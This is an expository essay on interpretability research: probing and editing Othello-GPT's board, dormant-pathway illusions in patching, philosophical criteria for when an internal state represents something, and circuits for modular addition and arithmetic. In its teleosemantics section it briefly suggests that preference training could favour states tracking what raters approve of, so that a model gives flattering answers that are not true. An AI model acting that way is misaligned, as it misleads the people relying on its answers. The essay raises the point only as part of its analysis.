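The new directions also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine" or "yours" at each layer instead of adjusting activations in many small steps. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as the older method did. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc and reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02. Since researchers can change the encoding by simple addition, it is hard to argue that only a powerful probe could construct it.

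*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares the probes with a simple predictor that uses who placed each disc but ignores flips. For the labels black, white and empty, the predictor gets 80% of squares right and the linear probe gets 74%, so the probe's score is no evidence that the network keeps track of the board. For "mine" and "yours", the predictor gets 81% and the linear probe gets 99%, and the difference has to come from flips.

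Some board structure appears even without training. Each probe contains a vector for every square, and Li and colleagues plotted these vectors. Neighbouring squares formed a fairly clear grid for the trained network and a jumbled version of it for the untrained one. They think even a random projection of the moves preserves some information about the board. A board-shaped plot is therefore weak evidence about what the network has learned, and no evidence about whether the network uses that structure.

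### Does the network always need the board?

Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes got all 64 squares of the board right with the earliest layer at which Othello-GPT's top predictions were all legal moves. From about move 30, the predictions were sometimes all legal at an earlier layer than the one at which the probes got the whole board right, and this became more common towards the end of the game. These cases do not fit the natural account of Othello-GPT, in which it works out the board first and then uses it to find the legal moves.

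Late in the game, few squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move, so the network may be able to find legal moves with a shortcut, such as checking for empty squares surrounded by certain discs. Even so, when the researchers edited the board after move 30, the average number of errors fell from 1.988 to 0.112. Editing the board was enough to change the predictions, but this doesn't show that the network needed a complete board to make them. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for the same task, or that early layers produce a rough prediction, which later layers correct using the board.

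The network is also less reliable late in the game. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability the network assigns to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by move 58. This is compatible with the much lower figure from Li and colleagues, who counted only how often the top prediction was illegal.

### Replications and changes to the rules

Later studies found the board in other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needs no labels. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), linear encodings of the board appear even in a network with one layer and one attention head, and get stronger in deeper networks. Decoding the board doesn't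 guarantee that these networks use it either, because edits to shallow networks have often failed.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested whether networks use the board information that probes can read from them. They trained networks on pairs of games with different rules, including one in which trapped discs disappear instead of flipping. Directions from a probe trained on one game could edit the network's representation of the board in the other game nearly as well as directions from that game's own probe. The network therefore seems to encode the board in much the same way for both games.

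More seriously, evidence that one network uses a board doesn't automatically transfer to another with the same design but different training data. Li and colleagues also trained a version of the network on about 112,000 championship games. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best non-linear probe had an error rate of 9.4%. Cao and colleagues describe later work by Vafa and others, who found that this version doesn't treat the same board as the same state. It predicts a move after one opening and rejects it after another that leads to the same position. Replacing even a small share of its moves with other legal ones makes most of its games invalid.

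In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) changed the rules of the game but kept the network and its training the same. In some versions, players could place a disc next to any of their own without trapping anything. In others, trapped discs never flipped. The researchers edited boards mainly by using the directions from a linear probe, or by training a small network to turn a board into a complete activation vector and overwriting the original activation with it. They scored edits from −1, where the predictions match the original board, to +1, where the predictions match the altered one.

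| Rules | Decoding score (1 is perfect) | Edit with probe directions | Overwriting the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, with flips | 0.947 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

The last row is a clear case of information that a probe can read but the network does not use. Under these rules, every game fills the same checkerboard in a different order, so a disc's colour depends only on its square. A probe can read the colour perfectly, even from an untrained network. The network can predict the moves just as well without a separate record of colour, and changing the colour the probe reads leaves its predictions almost unchanged.

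The row above it is harder to interpret. With adjacent placement, legal moves depend on colour, so a network that predicts them well must use information about colour in some form, yet the edits failed. When Brodjian and colleagues trained the overwriting method for a single point in the game, its score rose to +0.86. The original failure was therefore at least partly due to the editing method, so a failed edit is poor evidence that a model doesn't use the information being edited.

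They also tested at which layers edits work in standard Othello. Both methods worked best after the fourth and fifth of the eight layers and failed from the sixth onwards, although Nanda and colleagues had found their highest decoding accuracy in the later layers. By that stage, the network seems to be computing the legal moves, and the board is still readable but no longer has much effect. The layer with the best probe score is therefore a poor guide to where a model uses the information.

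### Dormant pathways

Interventions can also give misleading positive results. Some search methods train a direction until patching it has the effect the researchers want. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a direction can change a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use it.

Suppose a component's activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use the second number and would predict "Paris" if it were 1, but it is 0 for both landmarks. This component therefore does nothing to determine the city, and other parts of the model do that instead.

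Now patch along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The activation for the Eiffel Tower is $x_A = (1, 0)$, and the activation for the Colosseum is $x_B = (-1, 0)$. The patching formula gives

$$x_B' = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, and the model predicts "Paris" for the Colosseum. The researchers have combined the first number, which distinguishes the landmarks but doesn't affect the prediction, with the second, which affects the prediction but doesn't distinguish the landmarks. The patch has activated a dormant pathway, which makes it look as if they have found the direction that encodes the city when they haven't.

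Patching the whole component reveals the problem in this example. The result is $(1, 0)$, with the second number still at 0, and the model still predicts "Rome". A direction needs further checks if patching it has a large effect but patching the whole component that contains it has none.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in a real model. In sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model has to predict "Mary". A direction in one feed-forward layer appeared to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes very little to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream that did encode the positions, and confirmed its role by examining the components that write to it and read from it. They think patches inside feed-forward layers are especially prone to this illusion, but they don't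 reject patching.

The mathematics allows the feed-forward layer to contain two real encodings of the names' positions whose effects normally cancel out, in which case the direction wouldn't be an illusion. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because their results suggest that almost any feed-forward layer between two communicating components would contain such a pair. The same mechanism may explain why researchers can sometimes change a fact by editing weights in a layer that doesn't appear to store it.

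### Compensation and extreme edits

Compensation causes the opposite error. When researchers ablate a component that normally contributes to the output, a previously inactive one takes over, so the output hardly changes and the first component looks unnecessary. Nanda and colleagues suspect a similar effect is one reason they had to edit several layers of Othello-GPT. Another possible reason is that later layers can still read the original board from information earlier layers added to the residual stream. In one example from Li and colleagues, a disc they had flipped at one layer returned to its original colour at the next.

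An edit can change a probe's output while barely affecting the model's prediction. Brodjian and colleagues trained networks to predict what an observer would see as two discs moved around a simple world. They edited the activation so that a linear probe decoded a new position for one disc, but the network's prediction of the next image barely changed. Overwriting the whole activation did move the disc in the predicted image. The probe had found directions that carry information about position but that researchers couldn't use to control it.

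Edits that push activations outside their normal range can also produce effects that don't occur on ordinary text. Suppose a unit in a later layer becomes active only when some number exceeds 5, and that number stays between −1 and 1 on ordinary text. Setting it to 20 activates the unit and may change the output dramatically. The extreme amplification of the bridge feature carries this risk. Chawla and colleagues took a milder version of it by editing all eight layers at once to get the strongest effect, which they acknowledge may have been more than necessary.

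Unusual states don't always spoil an experiment. Othello-GPT handled impossible boards very well. But in the version with adjacent placement and flips, the overwriting method scored +0.78 on boards a game could reach and only +0.61 on impossible ones. Researchers can keep edits within the normal range where possible, and can also compare the result with that of an equally large edit in a random direction.

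*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists three assumptions behind claims based on patching. The components under test must account for all the routes by which the model produces the behaviour, the patch must not open a dormant route, and the measured output must reflect the property of interest. None of the ten interpretability papers that Lin and Liu examined had a section setting out the paper's assumptions. Those assumptions might have been justified, but readers could not easily tell.

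### What a good intervention supports

A good intervention supports the claim that changing a particular state changes a particular behaviour under the tested conditions. For Othello-GPT, the state is the direction for who owns a disc, and the behaviour is the choice of moves. The conditions include training on random games and editing one disc at a time. Within those limits, the evidence that the model uses this state is about as strong as any in the field, because the edits change its predicted moves to a specific new set that the researchers worked out in advance. This evidence doesn't show that the network needs its representation of the board for every move, or that a language model trained on text about Othello uses a board in the same way.

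An equally good test for the raven would be to replace the part of the activation for "raven" that a probe for "bird" reads with the corresponding part from "trout". If the model then stopped predicting "nest" after "The raven laid its eggs in a" but still predicted "black" when asked about the raven's colour, that would be good evidence that it uses this part to predict where ravens lay their eggs. But the experiment would not settle premise 4, because the result would be the same if this part only tracked which animals appear near the word "nest".

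## When an internal state represents something

Premise 4 is that the state a model uses represents Z rather than a correlate of Z. The edits to Othello-GPT's board are good evidence that a particular state affects the network's moves, but they don't establish exactly what that state represents. Settling this requires an account of what a representation is, and machine learning researchers and philosophers mean different things by the word.

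### Two senses of "representation"

In machine learning, almost any list of numbers that a network computes between its input and its output counts as a representation. The vector at "raven" in layer 6 is a representation regardless of what it contains, and a network with random weights has as many representations as a trained one. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) accept this usage as productive for engineers, who can compare and edit activations without a theory of what they mean, but object when researchers move from it to claims about how a model represents the world.

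In the philosophy of cognitive science, a representation stands in for something else, and the system uses it as a stand-in. Carrying information is not enough to make something a representation. For example, tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but no part of the tree uses it (*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, 2026). *Use and usability* (2026), which compares how several fields use the word "representation", adopts "internal state" as a neutral term for a state that may or may not be a representation.

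Philosophers and cognitive scientists posit representations to explain behaviour. If a squirrel can reach a bird feeder from any part of the garden, one explanation is that its brain contains something like a map that it uses to find its way. The squirrel doesn't have to be aware of the map. Similarly, one can ask whether layer 6 of a language model represents something without asking whether the model has thoughts.

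### Harding's criteria

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions that philosophers widely endorse and turns each into an experiment:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses this information to perform a task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

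She splits the network at some layer. The earlier layers produce the activation $h$ and the later layers read it. To test for information, researchers train a probe and measure its average loss $L$ on new examples, in bits. The loss puts a floor under the mutual information:

$$I(Z;h) \ge H(Z) - L$$

If half the words are nouns and half are verbs, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations contain at least 0.8 bits of information about whether a word is a noun or a verb.

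Testing for use is harder because nobody knows how the later layers read the information. Harding treats probes as proxies for the ways they might read it. By default, a plausible proxy is linear and no larger than it needs to be. An edit $a$ to the activation satisfies her ablate condition if it makes every accurate and plausible probe $g$ less certain about the property:

$$H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))$$

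Suppose a probe gives "singular" a probability of 0.95 and "plural" 0.05, an entropy of 0.29 bits. An edit that moves both to 0.5 raises the entropy to 1 bit. The edit must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties nearly unchanged, or researchers won't know which lost information caused the effect. They can't test every probe or every other property, so Harding suggests training several probes and treating them as a sample.

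If a system uses the information in an internal state, removing that information should make its output worse in the expected way. Suppose a model completes "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If ablating the information about whether the subject is singular or plural produced an even split, that would be evidence that the model used this information. A switch to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would not be, even if the model did worse at its task, because it would still choose the singular verb 99% of the time.

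### BERT and the waltzes

The test for misrepresentation starts from a mistake by the model. Harding imagines a version of BERT, trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, that wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that it has read "waltzes" as a verb, as in "John waltzes across the room".

To check this, the researcher applies what Harding calls a correct intervention. She changes the activation so that the probes' outputs move towards the right answer, "noun", while the outputs of probes for other properties, such as the part of speech of "danced", stay roughly the same. If BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, this supports the explanation. If nothing changes, the mistake has some other source, or the researcher is looking at the wrong layer.

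The edit might push BERT towards accepting any sentence. To test this, the researcher could make the same edit to "John waltzes across the room", where "waltzes" is a verb. If the edit works by changing the part of speech BERT assigns to the word, BERT should become less likely to accept that sentence.

A misrepresentation is different from a missing representation. If no probe could tell nouns from verbs in BERT's activations, BERT could not misrepresent the part of speech of "waltzes". The explanation requires a state that normally tracks parts of speech but indicates the wrong one for this word.

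Common methods of intervention have weaknesses when judged by these tests. The repeated deletions that Elazar and colleagues used on BERT make linear probes as uncertain as possible, which is more than the ablate condition requires, and they can damage other properties whose directions overlap with the deleted ones. Patching copies in a state from another sentence, so using it requires assuming that the model represents that other sentence correctly, which may be in doubt.

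### Yetman's conditions

In *Representation in large language models*, Cameron Yetman gives four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature. He doesn't claim that all four are necessary. His running example is a map of Toronto.

| Condition | A driver's map of Toronto | Othello-GPT's board |
|---|---|---|
| Information: the state carries information about the feature | The map matches the streets | Probes can recover the board |
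| Exploitability: the system can use that information | The driver can read the map | A linear probe can read it, so later layers could too |
| Behaviour: using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature | She can find her way from any starting point | The network predicts legal moves in unfamiliar games |
| Role: the state is part of the mechanism behind that behaviour | She turns where the map shows a turn | Edits to the board change the predicted moves |

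The conditions rule out some cases that a looser account would count as representation. If the driver can only use the map to soak up spilled milk, she is using the paper, not the information on it. The map also carries information about which inks the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent them, because nothing the driver does has to do with ink. Without some restriction like this, almost everything would represent almost everything else, because most things are correlated with many others.

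The role condition often determines whether a language model's internal state counts as a representation. Brodjian and colleagues studied a game without flipping, in which a probe could read the disc colours, but those colours seem to meet only the first two conditions and not the role condition.

Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a single task. A map of Toronto helps explain how someone gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but it would also explain a trip between any two other points in the city. His own conditions require robust behaviour, meaning that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt it.

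It is debatable how much this differs from Harding's approach, because robustness also depends on the task. Yetman discusses McCoy and colleagues' finding that BERT tended to classify a sentence as implied by a premise if all of the sentence's words appeared in the premise. This shortcut works on many common test sets but fails badly on sentences designed to expose it. Yetman accepts that whether BERT's behaviour counts as robust depends on whether one wants to explain its performance on the common test sets or on the sentences designed to expose the shortcut.

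### Must a representation be able to go wrong?

Yetman drops Harding's third criterion, misrepresentation. He imagines a map that shows Toronto's highways correctly and gets everything else wrong. A driver who stays on the highways does just as well with it as with a perfect map, while a driver who holds a perfect map the wrong way round reliably gets lost. Since accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for success, Yetman concludes that criteria for representation need not mention misrepresentation.

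The two maps are good evidence against a simple link between accuracy and success. But Harding's criterion requires only that the state *could* be wrong, and the highways-only map meets it, since it is wrong about every side street. A counterexample would have to be a representation that couldn't be wrong about anything. Yetman suggests knowledge, because nobody can know something false. However, a person who knows that a shop is open also believes it, and that belief would have been false if the shop had closed early.

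The criterion also accounts for error, which Yetman's conditions don't. Suppose a state becomes active at "raven" and occasionally at "ravenous". The natural description is that it represents ravens and sometimes misfires. But the state also carries information about "raven or ravenous", and under that description it makes no errors. Without an account of error, there is no reason to prefer the first description. Yetman doesn't need such an account because he explicitly leaves aside what determines the content of a model's representations, but premise 4 is about what determines that content.

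Othello-GPT gives more probability to illegal moves late in the game. Researchers could also test whether the probes decode a wrong board in those cases, and whether correcting the internal board state removes the illegal moves. If it did, the same state would explain both the network's successes and some of its failures.

### What is the state about?

The "raven or ravenous" puzzle is a version of what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. In Landau and Keren's example, a brain state that dogs normally cause also becomes active when someone sees a horse in poor light. If the state represented whatever caused it, it would represent both dogs and badly lit horses, so it could never be wrong. The state could also represent something between the dog and the brain in the causal chain, such as the pattern of reflected light or the image on the retina. Correlation alone isn't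 enough to determine which of these it represents.

Researchers can narrow the options by choosing cases in which the candidates come apart. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* gives the example of a probe for politicians. Every text about a politician also concerns a person and something political, so the negative examples have to separate the three:

| Text about | Politician | Person | Political |
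|---|---|---|---|
| A senator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A violinist | No | Yes | No |
| A tax bill | No | No | Yes |
| A political journalist | No | Yes | Yes |

If the negative examples are all about tax bills, a probe can succeed by detecting people. If they include both violinists and tax bills, it can still succeed by detecting people in political contexts. Only the journalist example rules that out.

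The same method shows that Othello-GPT's state for a square represents ownership rather than colour. When the turn passes, a disc that isn't flipped keeps its colour but switches between "mine" and "yours", and the state along the direction that Nanda and colleagues found switches too.

But the state could still represent a different property. Under the rules of Othello, a disc can anchor the far end of a trapped line exactly when it belongs to the player about to move. "Mine" and "able to anchor a line for me" therefore apply to the same discs in every possible position. Different rules could separate the two properties, but a network trained under those rules would be a different network. Harding accepts that when researchers can't change the information about one property without changing the information about another, there may be no fact about which of the two the state represents.

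In this case, the indeterminacy is harmless because both descriptions predict the same moves. It matters more with truth. A model trained only on texts from before the 1980s, when most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, might have a truth direction that gives a high score to "Stress causes most stomach ulcers". That score is wrong if the direction represents truth, but right if it represents what experts believed at the time. The probe's score and the effect of any edit are the same either way.

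Researchers can separate truth from popular belief fairly easily by using common misconceptions such as "Bats are blind". Separating truth from expert belief is much harder, because the people who label the statements rely on experts themselves. A made-up story in which the experts are wrong could help. For example, every expert at a museum might think that Vermeer painted a picture that, in the story, Ella painted last winter. A direction that matched the story's facts would be tracking something other than expert opinion, at least within stories.

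Levinstein and Herrmann's results with negated statements ruled out one simple hypothesis about what the probes had found. They leave open whether the probed states represent the property in question because, as Yetman points out, a state can carry information about a property through a correlate. For example, cells in the first visual area of the brain respond directly to patterns on the retina, and the brain uses them to learn about objects. A correlate is therefore a problem only if the model's behaviour follows the correlate rather than the property when the two differ.

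Another approach is to determine what a state represents from its role in the computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that, at least in some cases, a state's role in an abstract model of the network's algorithm captures what it represents. If a variable in that algorithm stands for the owner of square E5, the matching state in the network does too. This works well when researchers already know what the algorithm's inputs stand for. It doesn't explain why the inputs stand for moves in Othello rather than moves in another game with the same structure.

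### Functions acquired in training

Teleosemantic theories answer the disjunction problem by appealing to function. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood made hearts useful in the past, and a heart that fails to pump is defective. Similarly, these theories say that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. If evolution favoured a brain state because it indicated dogs, it is in error when a horse activates it.

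The philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that learning, like evolution, can give a state a function. Training a language model keeps changes to its weights that reduce its prediction errors. If training kept a state because it carried information about ravens, then carrying that information is its function. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) uses this idea to argue that some language models have states that are about the world, regardless of how people interpret them.

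The models were trained to predict words, so the state for "raven" may have survived because it helped to predict what people write about ravens. In that case, its function might concern texts rather than birds. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that fine-tuning on human preferences gives some models functions that involve the world. If people prefer factually correct answers, training will favour states that help the model give them. They also think that pre-training on text alone could be enough in some limited domains.

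They don't think that adding images solves the problem. Suppose millions of people had implants that recorded everything they see, hear and do, and a network learned to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. Its training data would be far richer than text, but would still consist of records of other people's contact with the world. They think whether a state represents something depends on how it came to have its function, and a network trained on images might lack the right history while one trained on text has it.

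However, a state's function is often compatible with several accounts of what it represents. Goldstein and Levinstein describe toads whose visual states respond to small, dark, moving objects. Toads with these states caught more flies. One theory holds that the states represent small, dark, moving things, but one could equally say that they represent flies, or food. Preference training raises the same difficulty. People reward answers that seem right to them, so a state's function might be to indicate what is true or what the rater will approve of. These usually coincide, but a flattering answer can win approval without being true.

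A deeper objection is that classical teleosemantic theories make representation depend on evolutionary history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact copy of a man. The copy, Swampman, has no evolutionary past, so on these theories his brain states represent nothing. Shea accepts that they represent nothing at first, but says they would acquire content as Swampman learned from the results of his actions.

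If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained language model, the two networks would give the same answers and the same results under every probe and intervention. If only the trained network had representations, no examination of the internals could reveal the difference. It is also unclear why researchers should care about this difference, since they usually want to explain how a model performs a task now, which may be a task nobody had in mind during training.

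Harding avoids this problem by letting researchers choose the task they want to explain and judging errors against that task. This is sensible for explaining why BERT rejects a sentence, but less satisfying as an account of what a state is really about, because the answer then depends partly on the researcher's question. Premise 4 is compatible with this dependence as long as the claim names the task.

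### The jet stream objection

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* considers the objection that Othello-GPT's board could be decodable from the network even if the network doesn't explicitly represent it. Jet streams, which are fast, narrow currents of air several miles up, are like this in a climate model. The model divides the atmosphere into cells, stores numbers such as wind speed, temperature and pressure for each, and updates each cell from its neighbours at every step. Jet streams appear in the simulation although no variable stands for them. A program built to detect jet streams could find them in the numbers, but nobody would say that the climate model understands them.

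Beckmann and Queloz reply that the network stores the board in a simple linear format, that the arrangement of its internal directions matches the layout of the board, and that changing the stored board changes the network's moves.

A linear probe can read the board, so a powerful probe isn't needed. But this doesn't show that the network represents the board, because a linear probe can also read information that a network never uses. Jet streams may not be hard to read from the simulation either, since wind speeds are already among its variables and a simple rule that looks for very fast winds at the right height would find many jet streams.

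To examine the structural match, Beckmann and Queloz plotted the probe directions for all the squares in two dimensions. Neighbouring squares were close together, and the rows and columns formed rough lines. They point out that this arrangement was not inevitable, because an ordinary program could store neighbouring squares at unrelated memory addresses. Such a program would still represent the board, so a structural match isn't necessary for representation. Beckmann and Queloz didn't test whether the network uses this arrangement, and they acknowledge that some of the pattern may come from the probing method.

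A structural match can also fail to determine what a state is about. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 sixty examples that paired colour names with numerical colour codes, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. When they rotated the whole colour space, which gave every name a new code but kept the relations between colours, the figure was 36%. When they shuffled the pairs at random, it was 13%. The test measured only GPT-3's answers, but the results suggest that it had learned how colours relate to one another. Those relations fitted the wrong colours as well as the right ones, so they couldn't by themselves make one part of the structure about red.

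Landau and Keren make a similar point about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 to explain why larger models tend to agree more about which inputs are similar. According to the hypothesis, the models are all converging on the structure of one underlying reality. Landau and Keren reply that even if two models organise their inputs in the same way, this doesn't show what either model's states are about. They also cite Gröger and colleagues, who found that larger models offer more opportunities for chance agreement. Controlling for this removed much of the reported convergence, although some local similarities remained.

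The causal reply is the strongest of the three, but it needs qualification. Moving the jet stream in a climate simulation would also change the paths of the simulated storms, so the simulation would pass a test based on causal effect alone.

The two cases differ in what the later steps respond to. In Othello-GPT, adding a single direction changes the owner of one square, and the predicted moves change as the rules require for the lines through that square. An experimenter who wanted to move a jet stream would have to rewrite the winds in many cells, and each cell would then affect only its neighbours. No step in the program takes the jet stream as an input. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* counts a state as a representation only if the system's operations depend on what the state is about.

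This difference is one of degree, and someone might still insist that the simulation represents jet streams in a thin sense. But the objection gets much of its force from the far more surprising claim that the simulation understands them, and that claim is about premise 5, not premise 4.

### Representing without understanding

A state can meet all of these criteria in a system that understands very little. For example, cells in the primary visual cortex clearly represent edges. They carry information about edges, other parts of the brain use that information, and that information is sometimes wrong. But few people would say that the primary visual cortex understands what an edge is.

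The philosophers who argue that language models have representations are cautious about what this shows. Yetman leaves open whether the representations amount to understanding, and even whether they are about the world or only about features of text. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that states with real content are probably not enough for understanding by themselves. Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models represent the world, but they find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models have beliefs and desires, which would also require stable dispositions to act.

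In the raven example, the best possible result at this stage would be a state that tracks birds even when birds appear without nests or nests without birds, that the model uses, and whose errors explain some of the model's mistakes. Such a state might still only help the model choose the word "nest", and the model could have it without being able to work out that a raven's egg will hatch.

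## From representation to understanding

Premise 5 requires evidence about how a model's states work together and how useful they are in new cases. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* argues that research on model internals has already produced such evidence.

Beckmann and Queloz reply to the view that language models only continue statistical patterns in text. The simplest such program counts how often "dog" and "cat" each follow "The best pet is a". They answer that the training task doesn't determine how a network carries it out. They take understanding to consist in grasping connections, so they look inside models for structures that connect things. Their strongest example comes from a very small network, in which researchers have traced nearly all of the computation.

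### Addition on a circle

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer network to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, so 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13. Each number was a separate token, and nothing in the input indicated that 56 comes after 55.

The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

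Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It treats each number as an angle, so that adding two numbers means making one turn after another. It does this on several circles at once. On a circle with frequency $k$, each step of 1 covers $k/113$ of a full turn, an angle of $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. To add $a$ and $b$, the network goes through four steps:

1. The embeddings supply the sine and cosine of the two angles, $\theta_a = w_k a$ and $\theta_b = w_k b$.
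2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine them into the sine and cosine of the total angle, using identities such as

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

3. The output layer gives every possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct.
4. The network adds up the scores from all the circles.

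The network mainly used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single circle would not separate the candidates well. With $k = 14$, eight steps cover 112/113 of a turn, so 21 lands almost exactly where 13 does. The other circles put the two numbers further apart. If all five count equally, the scores for 55 + 71 are:

| Candidate answer | Score on the circle with k = 14 | Total over five circles |
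|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 14 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 21 | 0.998 | 1.40 |

### Separating the rule from memorised answers

The evidence from this network supports the first three premises well. The method found waves in the embeddings, the attention weights and the feed-forward neurons. Six frequencies accounted for nearly everything in the embeddings, and 433 of the 512 neurons each closely followed a single frequency. The small number of frequencies matters because any list of 113 numbers can be written as a sum of enough waves.

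Ablations showed that the network uses these waves. Removing any one of the five main frequencies from the output made the predictions much worse, while removing all the others reduced the network's loss, a measure of its error, by 70%. When the researchers removed the ten directions for the five sines and cosines from the feed-forward activations, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

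They then repeated two of the ablations on versions of the network saved during training. In one, they kept only the five frequencies, to see how well the rule worked without memorised answers. In the other, they removed the five frequencies and tested the network on its training pairs. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so a network that relied on them should perform almost as well without these five.

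For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs, and its performance on them did not depend on the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000 passes, it was switching from memory to the rule. Removing the frequencies did more and more damage, although the network's ordinary loss stayed flat on both the training pairs and the unseen ones. The jump in accuracy came only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed what was left of the memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar pressure towards simplicity, the jump never happened.

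Premise 4 needs more care because the circles alone don't make the states for 55 and 71 numbers, or even make the operation addition, although the states behave as those numbers should in every sum. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows why in a study of networks that multiply modulo a prime number. These networks had seemed to use every frequency at once, and earlier researchers suspected a messier method. The paper attributes the apparent messiness to the earlier analysis, which used waves suited to addition.

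Multiplication becomes addition if the numbers are arranged around the circle in a different order. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, their product is the fifth power, which is 5. Direct multiplication gives the same result, because 12 wraps around to 5. The networks use the same method, so a similar circle can serve for adding or multiplying, depending on which token has which place on it. This ambiguity causes no problem in these experiments because the researchers know what the tokens stand for.

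### Does the small network understand addition?

To support premise 5, Beckmann and Queloz point out that one rule now covers thousands of sums that the network had handled as separate facts. The rule also gives correct answers to sums that were not in the training data, and it relies on geometric relations that hold. They conclude that the circuit functionally satisfies philosophers' main conditions for explanatory understanding.

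This is strong evidence that the network has a general rule, but that may not be enough for understanding, since a pocket calculator has one too. The network learned its rule from examples, while engineers built in the calculator's. That learning is impressive, but it is hard to see why the origin of a rule should affect what the finished device understands.

The network can also do very little with its rule. It cannot subtract 71 from 13 to get back to 55, and its numbers have no link to hours or days. Hills expects someone who understands a thing to be able to explain it as well as handle new cases, and the network can only handle new cases, in a narrow way. "Principled understanding of addition modulo 113" is a fair description as long as readers know how Beckmann and Queloz define the term, but most people would expect more from understanding in the ordinary sense.

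### Many partial rules

The result doesn't necessarily hold even for other small networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier studies in which changing the training settings produced different circuits for the same sums. Nanda and colleagues warn that large models solve harder tasks with more and larger circuits, and that their own analysis took a lot of manual work.

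Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied arithmetic in four language models, mainly Llama3-8B. They gave it prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and patched in activations from other problems to find which parts affected the answer. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the minus sign to the last position, and feed-forward layers in the second half of the model produced the answer there. When they set everything outside this circuit to its average value, the model kept 96% of its performance.

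About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5%, did most of the computation. Of these neurons, 91% matched a simple pattern. One became active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when, for example, the first number was even. No single neuron picks out 158, but many of them raise its score slightly, and it ends up with the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

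Switching off all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the sums that type applies to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other sums fell less. The researchers also examined earlier versions of another model, Pythia-6.9B. The partial rules developed gradually and accounted for most of the model's arithmetic performance from the earliest version that was any good at arithmetic. There was no late takeover like the one in the modular network.

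This evidence has three limits. The researchers chose the patterns by looking at neurons and picking out what a person could recognise, so a neuron might fit one of their categories and also do something they had no category for. Llama3-8B also treats every number up to 1,000 as a single token, which makes it much harder for the model to add digit by digit, as children learn to do. The models had to answer immediately, so the study provides little evidence about what a model can do when it writes out its steps.

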